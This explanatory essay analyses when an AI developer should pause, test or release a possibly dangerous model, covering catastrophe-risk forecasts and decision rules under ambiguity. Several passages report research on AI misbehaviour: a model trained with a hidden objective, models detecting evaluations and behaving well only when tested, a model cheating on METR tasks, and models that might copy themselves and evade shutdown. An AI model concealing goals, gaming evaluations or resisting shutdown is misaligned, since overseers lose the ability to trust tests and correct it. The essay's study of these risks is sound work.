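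Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, as a real example of a voluntary test. Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. Project Glasswing shows that a firm may do so, but not whether the group was the right size or whether other developers would do the same.

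A small release protects best against harms that grow with the number of users and that the developer can halt. It protects much less if a single user could cause a catastrophe, or if someone could steal and copy the model. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, testing serves no purpose if the developer cannot withdraw the product afterwards. The regulator can then only allow or forbid the release.

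### What could a pause teach that continued work could not?

A developer can often test its current model while training the next one. Pausing to learn more is therefore worthwhile only if it produces information that continued work would not, or provides it before an irreversible step. A pause may free researchers and computing power for testing, or let researchers finish studying one model before a stronger one makes their results out of date. But some facts about stronger models will remain unknown until somebody builds one.

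How much developers could learn from a pause also depends on what safety tests can detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. The experiment involved one model with a planted goal, so it does not give a general detection rate. But it suggests that testers without the right access could learn little from a year of testing.

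A model might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the pair correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline. This ability makes a test that finds no problems less reassuring, although it does not prove that a model will behave better when tested.

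In the running example, suppose that a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did. The test would then catch 40 percent of dangerous models instead of 80 percent. Its value would fall from 22.6 to 8.2, and a year's pause to run it would no longer be worthwhile.

Testing can be dangerous too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If the year of testing carried even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss would be more than 10, as much as the loss from the delay.

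A pause might still be worthwhile if researchers used it to build a better test. If the developer could run the existing test without delay, and a year's work would raise its detection rate from 40 to 80 percent with no more false alarms, the improvement would be worth 14.4. That is more than the loss from a year's delay, even though pausing just to run the existing test would be a net loss.

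## How far apart are estimates of AI risk, and how much does new evidence move them?

A developer that doubts its estimate of the risk can compare it with other people's. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to 75 percent, partly because the forecasters answered different questions.

### Who gave which number

The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan reports the group's worked example of a "takeoff", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff would last about 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Spread evenly over that period, the risk is a hazard of about 7.7 percent a month.

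The table compares this figure with others. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives the results of a survey of AI researchers, and *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (IDM) describes an MIT panel of 272 experts. The other rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). It also collects forecasts from four leading AI models.

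| Who gave the estimate | Event and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of human control during a full-speed takeoff | 75% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Human extinction within the next few decades | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%, middle half 1–25% |
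| MIT panel, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | Median 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

### Different questions and real disagreement

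Much of the spread reflects how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The same panel gave a 2 percent chance to an event that killed a tenth of humanity. The MIT panel's high figures could therefore be consistent with LEAP's low ones, since $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe for the MIT panel.

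Estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. LEAP's median expert gives a 2 percent chance of the larger catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The AI Futures Project assumes rapid progress from the outset in its 75 percent estimate.

A forecast may also reflect the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. The median expert in LEAP gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who expects restrictions and pauses to work will give a lower probability of catastrophe. A developer that cited this lower probability as a reason not to pause would be removing one of the reasons the probability was lower. The developer needs to know the chance of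 catastrophe if it releases its model and the chance if it waits, and none of the estimates in the table gives both.

The most direct comparison available is between the AI Futures Project's 75 percent and LEAP's 10 percent for rapid progress. Part of the gap may exist because AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and because LEAP's experts may expect governments to slow a dangerous takeoff. But these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

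*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by AI models under human direction, concludes that differences in definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement. It notes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. The best evidence on why comes from two studies that asked people who disagreed the same question and then had them argue about it.

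### Two attempts to settle the disagreement by argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In an article written with the institute, Hadshar describes how 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

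The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

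The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them found through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

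The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

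Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well. The extreme definition of catastrophe does not seem to explain it either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent among the sceptics and 32 percent among the concerned. But both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned.

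The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned participants put it at 40 percent. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants reasoned from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

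Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the medians doesn't show how far apart experts in general are. The study is better evidence that informed people can discuss the same arguments for weeks and remain more than a hundredfold apart.

### What each side said would change its mind

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates. The sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations, and their top cruxes concerned new lethal technologies and AI models that sought power in harmful ways. The concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research, the study of how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

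One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap within a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned person from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

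A crux can still change one person's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it does not. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 25 percent. Any forecaster who follows Bayes' rule may expect her estimate to change, but she cannot expect it to rise on average, because she should then have raised it already.

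Events since 2023 have tested some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But across all 38 settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

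The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so a developer cannot yet use these track records to decide which side to believe.

### How estimates moved in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

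Those averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by that much. The other 74 percent stayed within a point of their first answer after nine months of rapid AI progress.

The scale measures importance, which could be good or bad, so these revisions are only indirect evidence about risk. LEAP's experts associate faster progress with more danger, but a forecaster could expect AI to matter more and governments to control it better. In the 2023 study, for example, one concerned participant halved their risk estimate from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public attention had made a slowdown more likely. This happened in the same months that GPT-4 showed how capable AI had become.

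Forecasts of capability are easier to check. In the same spring survey, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecast was close on four of them but 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

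Faster AI progress may raise estimates of catastrophe only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its four AI models to suppose that capabilities would reach the upper quarter of their own forecasts by March 2027. Their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. These answers call for some caution because, although AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists "if this, then what?" questions among the remaining challenges.

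### Why the same evidence can support different estimates

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

The highest time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, and more testing of the same kind would not show which to use. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The cheating is also evidence about how the model behaves, which a time horizon does not measure. One expert could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is not much more capable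 than earlier models, and another that it is far more capable and less trustworthy.

Safety tests have a similar weakness if models can recognise them. Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell a test from ordinary use, but this does not establish how many dangerous models would behave well only when tested. Experts who accept the finding can still disagree about how much a clean result should lower estimates of risk.

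In the running example, suppose one expert starts with a 10 percent probability that the model is dangerous and another starts with 60 percent. The table shows their probabilities after a test that wrongly flags 10 percent of safer models. In the first two rows, both believe the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models. In the last two, both believe it catches only 40 percent, because dangerous models can recognise it.

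| Starting probability | Believed detection rate | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 47% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% | 92% |
| 10% | 40% | 7% | 31% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 86% |

Releasing the model is better than abandoning it if the probability is below about 43 percent. When both experts trust the test, they agree on what to do after either result, even though their probabilities remain far apart. When both doubt it, the first would release the model and the second would abandon it, whatever the result. Two experts who both began at 30 percent but disagreed about how much to trust the test would end at 9 and 22 percent after a clean result.

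This ambiguity also weakens the crux that offered the best chance of bringing the two sides closer. A finding from METR can persuade sceptics only if they accept the way METR tested the model. Better tests would help, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, because the best models score close to the maximum.

### Is an average enough?

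Combining forecasts has a good record. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecaster. There is also a theoretical argument for using a single number. If a developer maximises expected value, the value of releasing its model is 100 − 1,100 × p, so only the average of the experts' estimates of p matters, not how widely they vary.

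But the developer must first choose how to average. Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe from a release at 0.12 percent and 20 percent, the final estimates of the median sceptic and the median concerned participant. (Those participants were estimating the risk from all AI until 2100, so this is only an illustration.) The ordinary average is 10.1 percent, just above the break-even probability of 9.1 percent, so the developer should abandon the model. Another common method multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7 percent, so the developer should release it. The choice of method determines the decision here, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to test the methods.

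The developer also has to choose whose estimates to include. In the 2022 tournament, a panel of mostly superforecasters would have produced a much lower risk estimate than a panel of mostly AI experts. Averaging cancels errors only when they go in different directions, and both groups erred in the same direction about AI progress.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, argues that these probabilities, unlike most forecasts policymakers encounter, do not come from a validated model or method. Stating them precisely therefore gives guesses false authority. If so, an average of them is also a guess. A range has the same problem, although it at least shows the lack of agreement.

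*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses a die to illustrate an alternative to giving a single probability. One side of the die has a star, three others might, and two do not, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper one "plausibility". Choosing a single probability between them would require an assumption about the three uncertain sides.

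A set of priors keeps those two bounds and describes the evidence on AI risk better than a single number does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, which an average alone doesn't show. Those figures cover all of the panel's questions, most of which are easier to forecast than the chance of catastrophe.

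The developer's range of risk estimates should include only those that answer its own question and that it cannot show to be mistaken. A range from the lowest to the highest number it can find, such as 0.1 to 75 percent, would mix different events, periods and assumptions, and would be too wide to guide a decision. Even the narrower range covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Analysts cannot assign a probability, or even a range of probabilities, to a kind of disaster that nobody has imagined, a problem that *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls "deep ambiguity". The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

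An average is good enough when every reasonable estimate leads to the same choice. If estimates of the probability that the model is dangerous range from 10 to 40 percent, the developer prefers releasing it to abandoning it throughout the range. If they range from 10 to 60 percent, release is worth 68 at 10 percent and −36 at 60 percent, and the developer needs a rule for deciding whether to release.

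## What should a developer do when it has a range of probabilities instead of one?

Suppose the developer cannot rule out any probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that its model is dangerous. It can release the model, abandon it, or pause for a year to run the test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safer ones. If it pauses, it will release the model only after a clean result.

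| Option | Average payoff if the model is safer | Average payoff if it is dangerous | Expected value at the best guess of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 89 | −120 | 26.3 |
| Pause and test | 70.1 | −34 | 38.9 |
| Abandon now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that trusts its best guess should pause. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for a developer that doesn't, and these rules lead to different choices.

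### Planning for the worst case

The best-known rule is maxmin, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived from assumptions about rational preference. The decision maker calculates each option's expected payoff under every prior in the set C and judges the option by the lowest:

value of an option = minimum over priors P in C of (expected payoff under P).

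Release has a worst case of −120 and the pause −34, so the developer should abandon the model.

The standard theory assumes that a person who prefers one option to another will still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that mixing can hedge against uncertainty. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, a player who tosses a coin to decide between red and black has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep the assumption only for mixing with an option whose payoff does not depend on the unknown facts. They also assume that a mix of two equally attractive options is never worse than either one. Together with some standard conditions, these assumptions imply that a person acts as if applying maxmin to a single set of priors.

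Maxmin can be so cautious that a developer that kept the full range of priors would turn down a perfect safety test. If the test showed that the model was dangerous, the year's delay would leave the developer with −10, while abandoning the model at once is worth 0.

Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, argue that few people are so pessimistic that only the worst case matters to them. They use a rule that gives a weight w to the worst case and the remaining weight to the best:

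value of an option = w × worst case + (1 − w) × best case.

Release is then worth 89 − 209w, so it is better than abandoning the model if w is below about 0.43. If the developer can also pause, pausing is best when w is between 0.18 and 0.67. These limits match the break-even probabilities for a single prior because, with the full range of priors, w plays the same role as the probability that the model is dangerous. A developer that cannot estimate that probability may find it just as hard to choose how pessimistic to be.

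### Avoiding the largest regret

Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested, the developer chooses the option with the smallest possible maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one for the true state of the world. Releasing a dangerous model has a regret of 120, since abandoning it would have been worth 0. Abandoning a safer model has a regret of 89. If releasing and abandoning are the only options, the developer should abandon the model.

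The developer could reduce its largest expected regret to about 51 by choosing at random, with a 43 percent chance of releasing the model, but few people would accept a company making this decision by lottery. Pausing to test has a regret of 18.9 if the model is safer and 34 if it is dangerous. Both are lower than 51, so a developer using minimax regret would pause.

A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the developer could also rush out a more powerful version, worth 130 if the model is safer and −300 if it is dangerous. The regret from abandoning a safer model would rise from 89 to 130, while the largest regret from releasing the original model would stay at 120. If pausing were not an option, under this rule the developer should then release the original model, even though it is no safer than before.

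### Separating beliefs from caution

Under maxmin, a wide set of priors may mean that the developer has little information or that it is very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their decision maker assigns a weight to each candidate probability model, calculates the option's expected payoff under each, and then averages a function φ of those payoffs:

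value of an option = sum over models of (weight of the model × φ(expected payoff under the model)).

The weights represent beliefs, and the shape of φ represents the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected value. If φ curves downward, models that predict bad outcomes count for more than their weights.

One common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, where a larger a means stronger ambiguity aversion. In the running example, the two types are the candidate models, with weights of 70 and 30 percent. Release is better than abandoning the model if

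0.70 × e^(−89a) + 0.30 × e^(120a) < 1,

which holds for a below about 0.0052. At that level, the developer would give up about 25 to avoid an ambiguous even chance of gaining or losing 100. If the developer can pause to test, it should do so unless a is above about 0.033. As a increases without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

The table compares the rules. The last column adds the option of pausing to test.

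| Rule | How it values an option | Motive | Release or abandon? | If a pause is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with one prior | Average payoff at the best guess | Use all beliefs, without extra caution | Release (26.3 against 0) | Pause |
| Maxmin | Lowest expected payoff in the set | Protect against the worst reasonable prior | Abandon (0 against −120) | Abandon |
| Weighted worst and best | w × lowest + (1 − w) × highest | Allow degrees of pessimism | Release if w is below 0.43 | Pause if w is 0.18 to 0.67 |
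| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best option | Limit mistakes in both directions | Abandon (regret of 89 against 120) | Pause |
| Smooth model | Weighted average of φ(expected payoff) | Separate beliefs from caution | Release if a is below 0.0052 | Pause if a is below 0.033 |

The pause does well under most of these rules because its results vary less than those of release and it still keeps most of the benefit of a safer model.

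### When the model itself may be wrong

A developer might have a best guess but fear that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a method from engineering, to this problem. The decision maker starts from a reference belief and considers alternatives, but the further an alternative lies from the reference, the less influence it has. With a reference belief of 30 percent,

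value of an option = minimum over q of (expected payoff at q + θ × distance of q from 30 percent).

Here q is an alternative probability that the model is dangerous. The distance is the relative entropy, q ln(q/0.30) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.70), which is zero when q is 30 percent and grows as q moves away from that value. A large θ means the developer trusts its reference belief.

Release is better than abandoning the model if θ is above about 193. At that threshold, the alternative that matters most is a 56 percent chance that the model is dangerous, which gives release an expected payoff of about −28. The distance term exactly offsets this loss.

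The limit of 193 is 1 divided by 0.0052, because robust control of this kind ranks options the same way as the smooth model with the exponential φ. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) establishes a related equivalence for decisions over time.

The results depend heavily on which probabilities the developer doubts. With θ at 250, a developer that doubted only the 30 percent would release the model. If it instead knew it had the safer type but doubted the 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the alternative that mattered most at the same θ would put that chance at about 45 percent, and the developer should abandon the model. When the potential loss is 1,000, even an unlikely error in the odds strongly affects the decision.

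Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily the available data could distinguish the reference belief from the alternatives. This works better for decisions about inflation or share prices, which have long records, than for a developer's decision about a single new model.

### Aiming for a result that is good enough

The rules so far select the best option by some measure. In robust satisficing, the developer first decides what result would be acceptable. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines it as choosing the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

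The developer must therefore decide what expected payoff is good enough. Suppose it wants at least 20. Releasing the model achieves this if the probability that the model is dangerous is at most 33 percent, and pausing to test achieves it up to 48 percent. Abandoning the model never does, so the developer should pause. If it would accept 0, it should abandon the model, which guarantees that payoff. If it wants at least 60, it should release, because releasing meets that target up to 14 percent and pausing only up to 10. A higher target can thus lead a developer to take more risk.

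Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, assess robust satisficing as used in long-term policy analysis, including the methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. One challenge they discuss is that the rule may itself depend on probabilities. This problem does not arise in the running example, because with a target of 20, the pause is good enough at every probability at which release is. But if the developer were also unsure about its rivals, release might do well in some circumstances and the pause in others. The developer would then need a way to decide which set of circumstances was wider, and counting them all equally would amount to treating them as equally likely.

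*Tough enough?* also raises the question of why anyone should settle for a good enough outcome instead of choosing the best option while giving extra weight to robustness. One practical answer is that organisations often have to meet a fixed standard, such as keeping the chance of catastrophe below a limit, but then the standard itself needs a justification.

These methods can also help a developer find new options. In a flood-planning example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts test policies across many plausible futures, use the failures to suggest new flood wall designs, and test again. An AI developer might similarly find that a release to a small group of users performs acceptably in more cases than either a full release or a long pause.

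### When ambiguity aversion favours release

In climate economics, ambiguity aversion can justify stricter policies, because the harm from emissions is harder to predict than the cost of reducing them. Huang and Yu find a similar effect in an investment problem, where a more ambiguity-averse investor is more eager to end the uncertainty by taking the payoff available now.

Halting AI development may not remove the uncertainty. Suppose a less careful rival will release a model if the developer abandons its own. The rival's model has between a 4.5 and 27 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so abandoning the developer's model could be worth from 50 to −200. Release still has a worst case of −120, which is better than −200, so under maxmin the developer should now release its model.

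Maximizing expected value can lead to the opposite choice. If the developer thought the rival's release had a 95 percent chance of being worth 50 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −200, abandoning its own model would be worth 37.5 on average, compared with 26.3 for releasing it at the best guess of 30 percent. Ambiguity aversion would then push the developer towards release, the more dangerous choice, for fear of an outcome it considered unlikely.

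The argument for release assumes that the developer would stop its rival from releasing by going first. If the rival would release anyway, the developer would add its own danger to the rival's. This assumption is especially important under maxmin, because a developer that wants to release needs only one sufficiently bleak prior about its rivals to justify it.

Worst-case planning can also mean missing good opportunities. Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, study when an owner should sell an asset or close a coal-fired power plant. They suggest that a worst-case rule may suit catastrophic climate risks but is harder to justify for ordinary investments, where it could lead people to reject projects that do well in favourable scenarios. They use the smooth model because it allows a less conservative response. AI development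 involves both a possible catastrophe and large ordinary benefits, so a developer cannot decide whether to use a worst-case rule just by asking which kind of problem it faces.

### Does the choice of the set decide everything?

A common objection to maxmin is that whoever chooses the set of priors also chooses the answer. The table shows the worst-case payoffs for four ranges of the probability that the model is dangerous.

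| Range of priors | Release now | Pause and test | Abandon now | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | 57.7 | 54.5 | 0 | Release |
| 10–40% | 5.4 | 28.5 | 0 | Pause |
| 10–60% | −36.4 | 7.6 | 0 | Pause |
| 0–100% | −120 | −34 | 0 | Abandon |

Only the top of the range matters here. The developer should release the model if the highest prior is below 18 percent, pause if it is between 18 and 67 percent, and abandon the model if it is above 67 percent. One expert with a higher estimate could therefore change the decision, but any number of experts with lower estimates would have no effect unless they persuaded the developer to drop the highest one.

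Using a single prior has a similar problem, because lowering the best guess from 30 to 15 percent would switch the decision from pausing to releasing immediately.

The decision rule also affects how much the set of probabilities matters. Minimax regret leads to the same choices as maxmin for the first three ranges, but still favours a pause for the full range. Minimax regret therefore gives less influence to whoever adds the most extreme prior.

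Another reply comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, in which the set is derived from a person's preferences, so nobody needs to choose it separately. But this makes the set harder to interpret because, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out, it may combine what a person believes with how much she dislikes ambiguity. If a developer planned for priors up to 60 percent, an outsider could not tell whether its evidence supported an estimate that high or the developer was just being careful.

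The smooth model avoids this problem but requires a weight for each prior, and a developer that has only a range of probabilities may be unable to supply those weights. Larry Epstein, who co-wrote the work on learning about Ellsberg's urns, argued in 2010 that some thought experiments undermine the model and its claim to separate beliefs from attitudes. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replied that the model handles the experiments naturally and in some respects better than maxmin. The reply defends the model's logic but does not show which weights a developer should use.

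*Objective and Subjective Rationality* helps show how much a decision depends on the rule. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected payoff across the set is at least as high as the alternative's. With a range of 10 to 40 percent, releasing the model is always better than abandoning it, so no expert whose estimate lies in that range should prefer to abandon it. But releasing is better than pausing only below 18 percent, so someone who favours the pause must justify the worst-case rule as well as the evidence for the range.

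The economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping to the status quo when neither option is better under every probability in the range. For a finished but unreleased model, the status quo could mean keeping it in the laboratory or following the company's announced release schedule. So to apply Bewley's rule, the developer must decide whether the burden of proof falls on releasing the model or on withholding it.

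### Catastrophes with no clear upper limit

The running example fixes the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, but the loss may be uncertain too. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme outcomes can dominate a decision even when they are very unlikely. His argument uses ordinary expected utility and does not require ambiguity aversion.

Whether extreme outcomes dominate the expected loss depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, a 0.5 percent chance of 2,000, a 0.25 percent chance of 4,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each probability were a quarter of the one before instead of half, the possibilities would add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability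 of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

Weitzman showed how limited evidence can produce a fat tail. With few observations, scientists are unsure of both the average outcome and the spread of possible outcomes. Allowing for both uncertainties makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with a known spread. If the value people place on an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as they approach total ruin, society should be willing to give up almost everything today for a little more protection, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

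William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs special assumptions about the tail and the value of avoiding ruin, and that societies do not spend without limit to avoid every tiny risk. Robert Pindyck showed that the infinite result disappears if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. Depending on that limit, a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one.

The case for caution can be strong even when the limit is finite. In one of Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the danger from AI rises over time but stays so low that the long-run probability of extinction seems almost negligible. Their planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, especially when the discount rate is low and AI-driven growth is fast.

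Häggström is wary of basing a decision on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. He notes that crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰. By some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could ever live, even a probability that small would mean trillions of expected deaths, and nobody could make everyday decisions that way. He thinks the expected loss from releasing an AI model deserves serious weight, but would not forbid release on that basis alone.

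Pausing may also have a fat tail, because it delays any protection AI might offer against other threats. Aaronson gives this as one reason for accepting some risk from AI. If the expected losses from releasing and pausing were both infinite, a developer could not use expected value to choose between them. Weitzman's argument therefore supports a pause only if the pause makes the worst outcomes less likely overall.

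The probability that a powerful new model causes a catastrophe may not be tiny. If it is a few percent, a developer can justify caution without relying on the far tail. The dismal theorem matters more for a developer that would otherwise dismiss the risk because its best estimate of the probability is very low.

### Are decision makers averse to ambiguity?

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 people from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of the participants, 43 were climate negotiators, and the rest included academic researchers and representatives of campaign groups and businesses. In interviews lasting about 15 minutes, each compared Ellsberg's known urn with three others. A correct bet was worth €50, but only one participant in 50 played for real money.

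In the first alternative, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all black. In the second, one expert said all the balls were red and another said all were black. In the third, Ellsberg's urn, the mix of red and black balls was unknown. Berger and Bosetti gave the same choices to 189 university students, with a prize of €15.

| Alternative to the known urn | Policymakers who preferred the known urn | Students who preferred the known urn |
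|---|---|---|
| Coin toss decides the colour | 30% | 17% |
| Two experts disagree | 51% | 62% |
| Unknown mix | 58% | 70% |

Given a choice between an urn with a known mix and one with an unknown mix, 27.5 percent of policymakers were indifferent and 15 percent preferred the unknown mix, so ambiguity aversion was common but far from universal. Only 18 percent were indifferent in all three comparisons, as expected utility theory requires.

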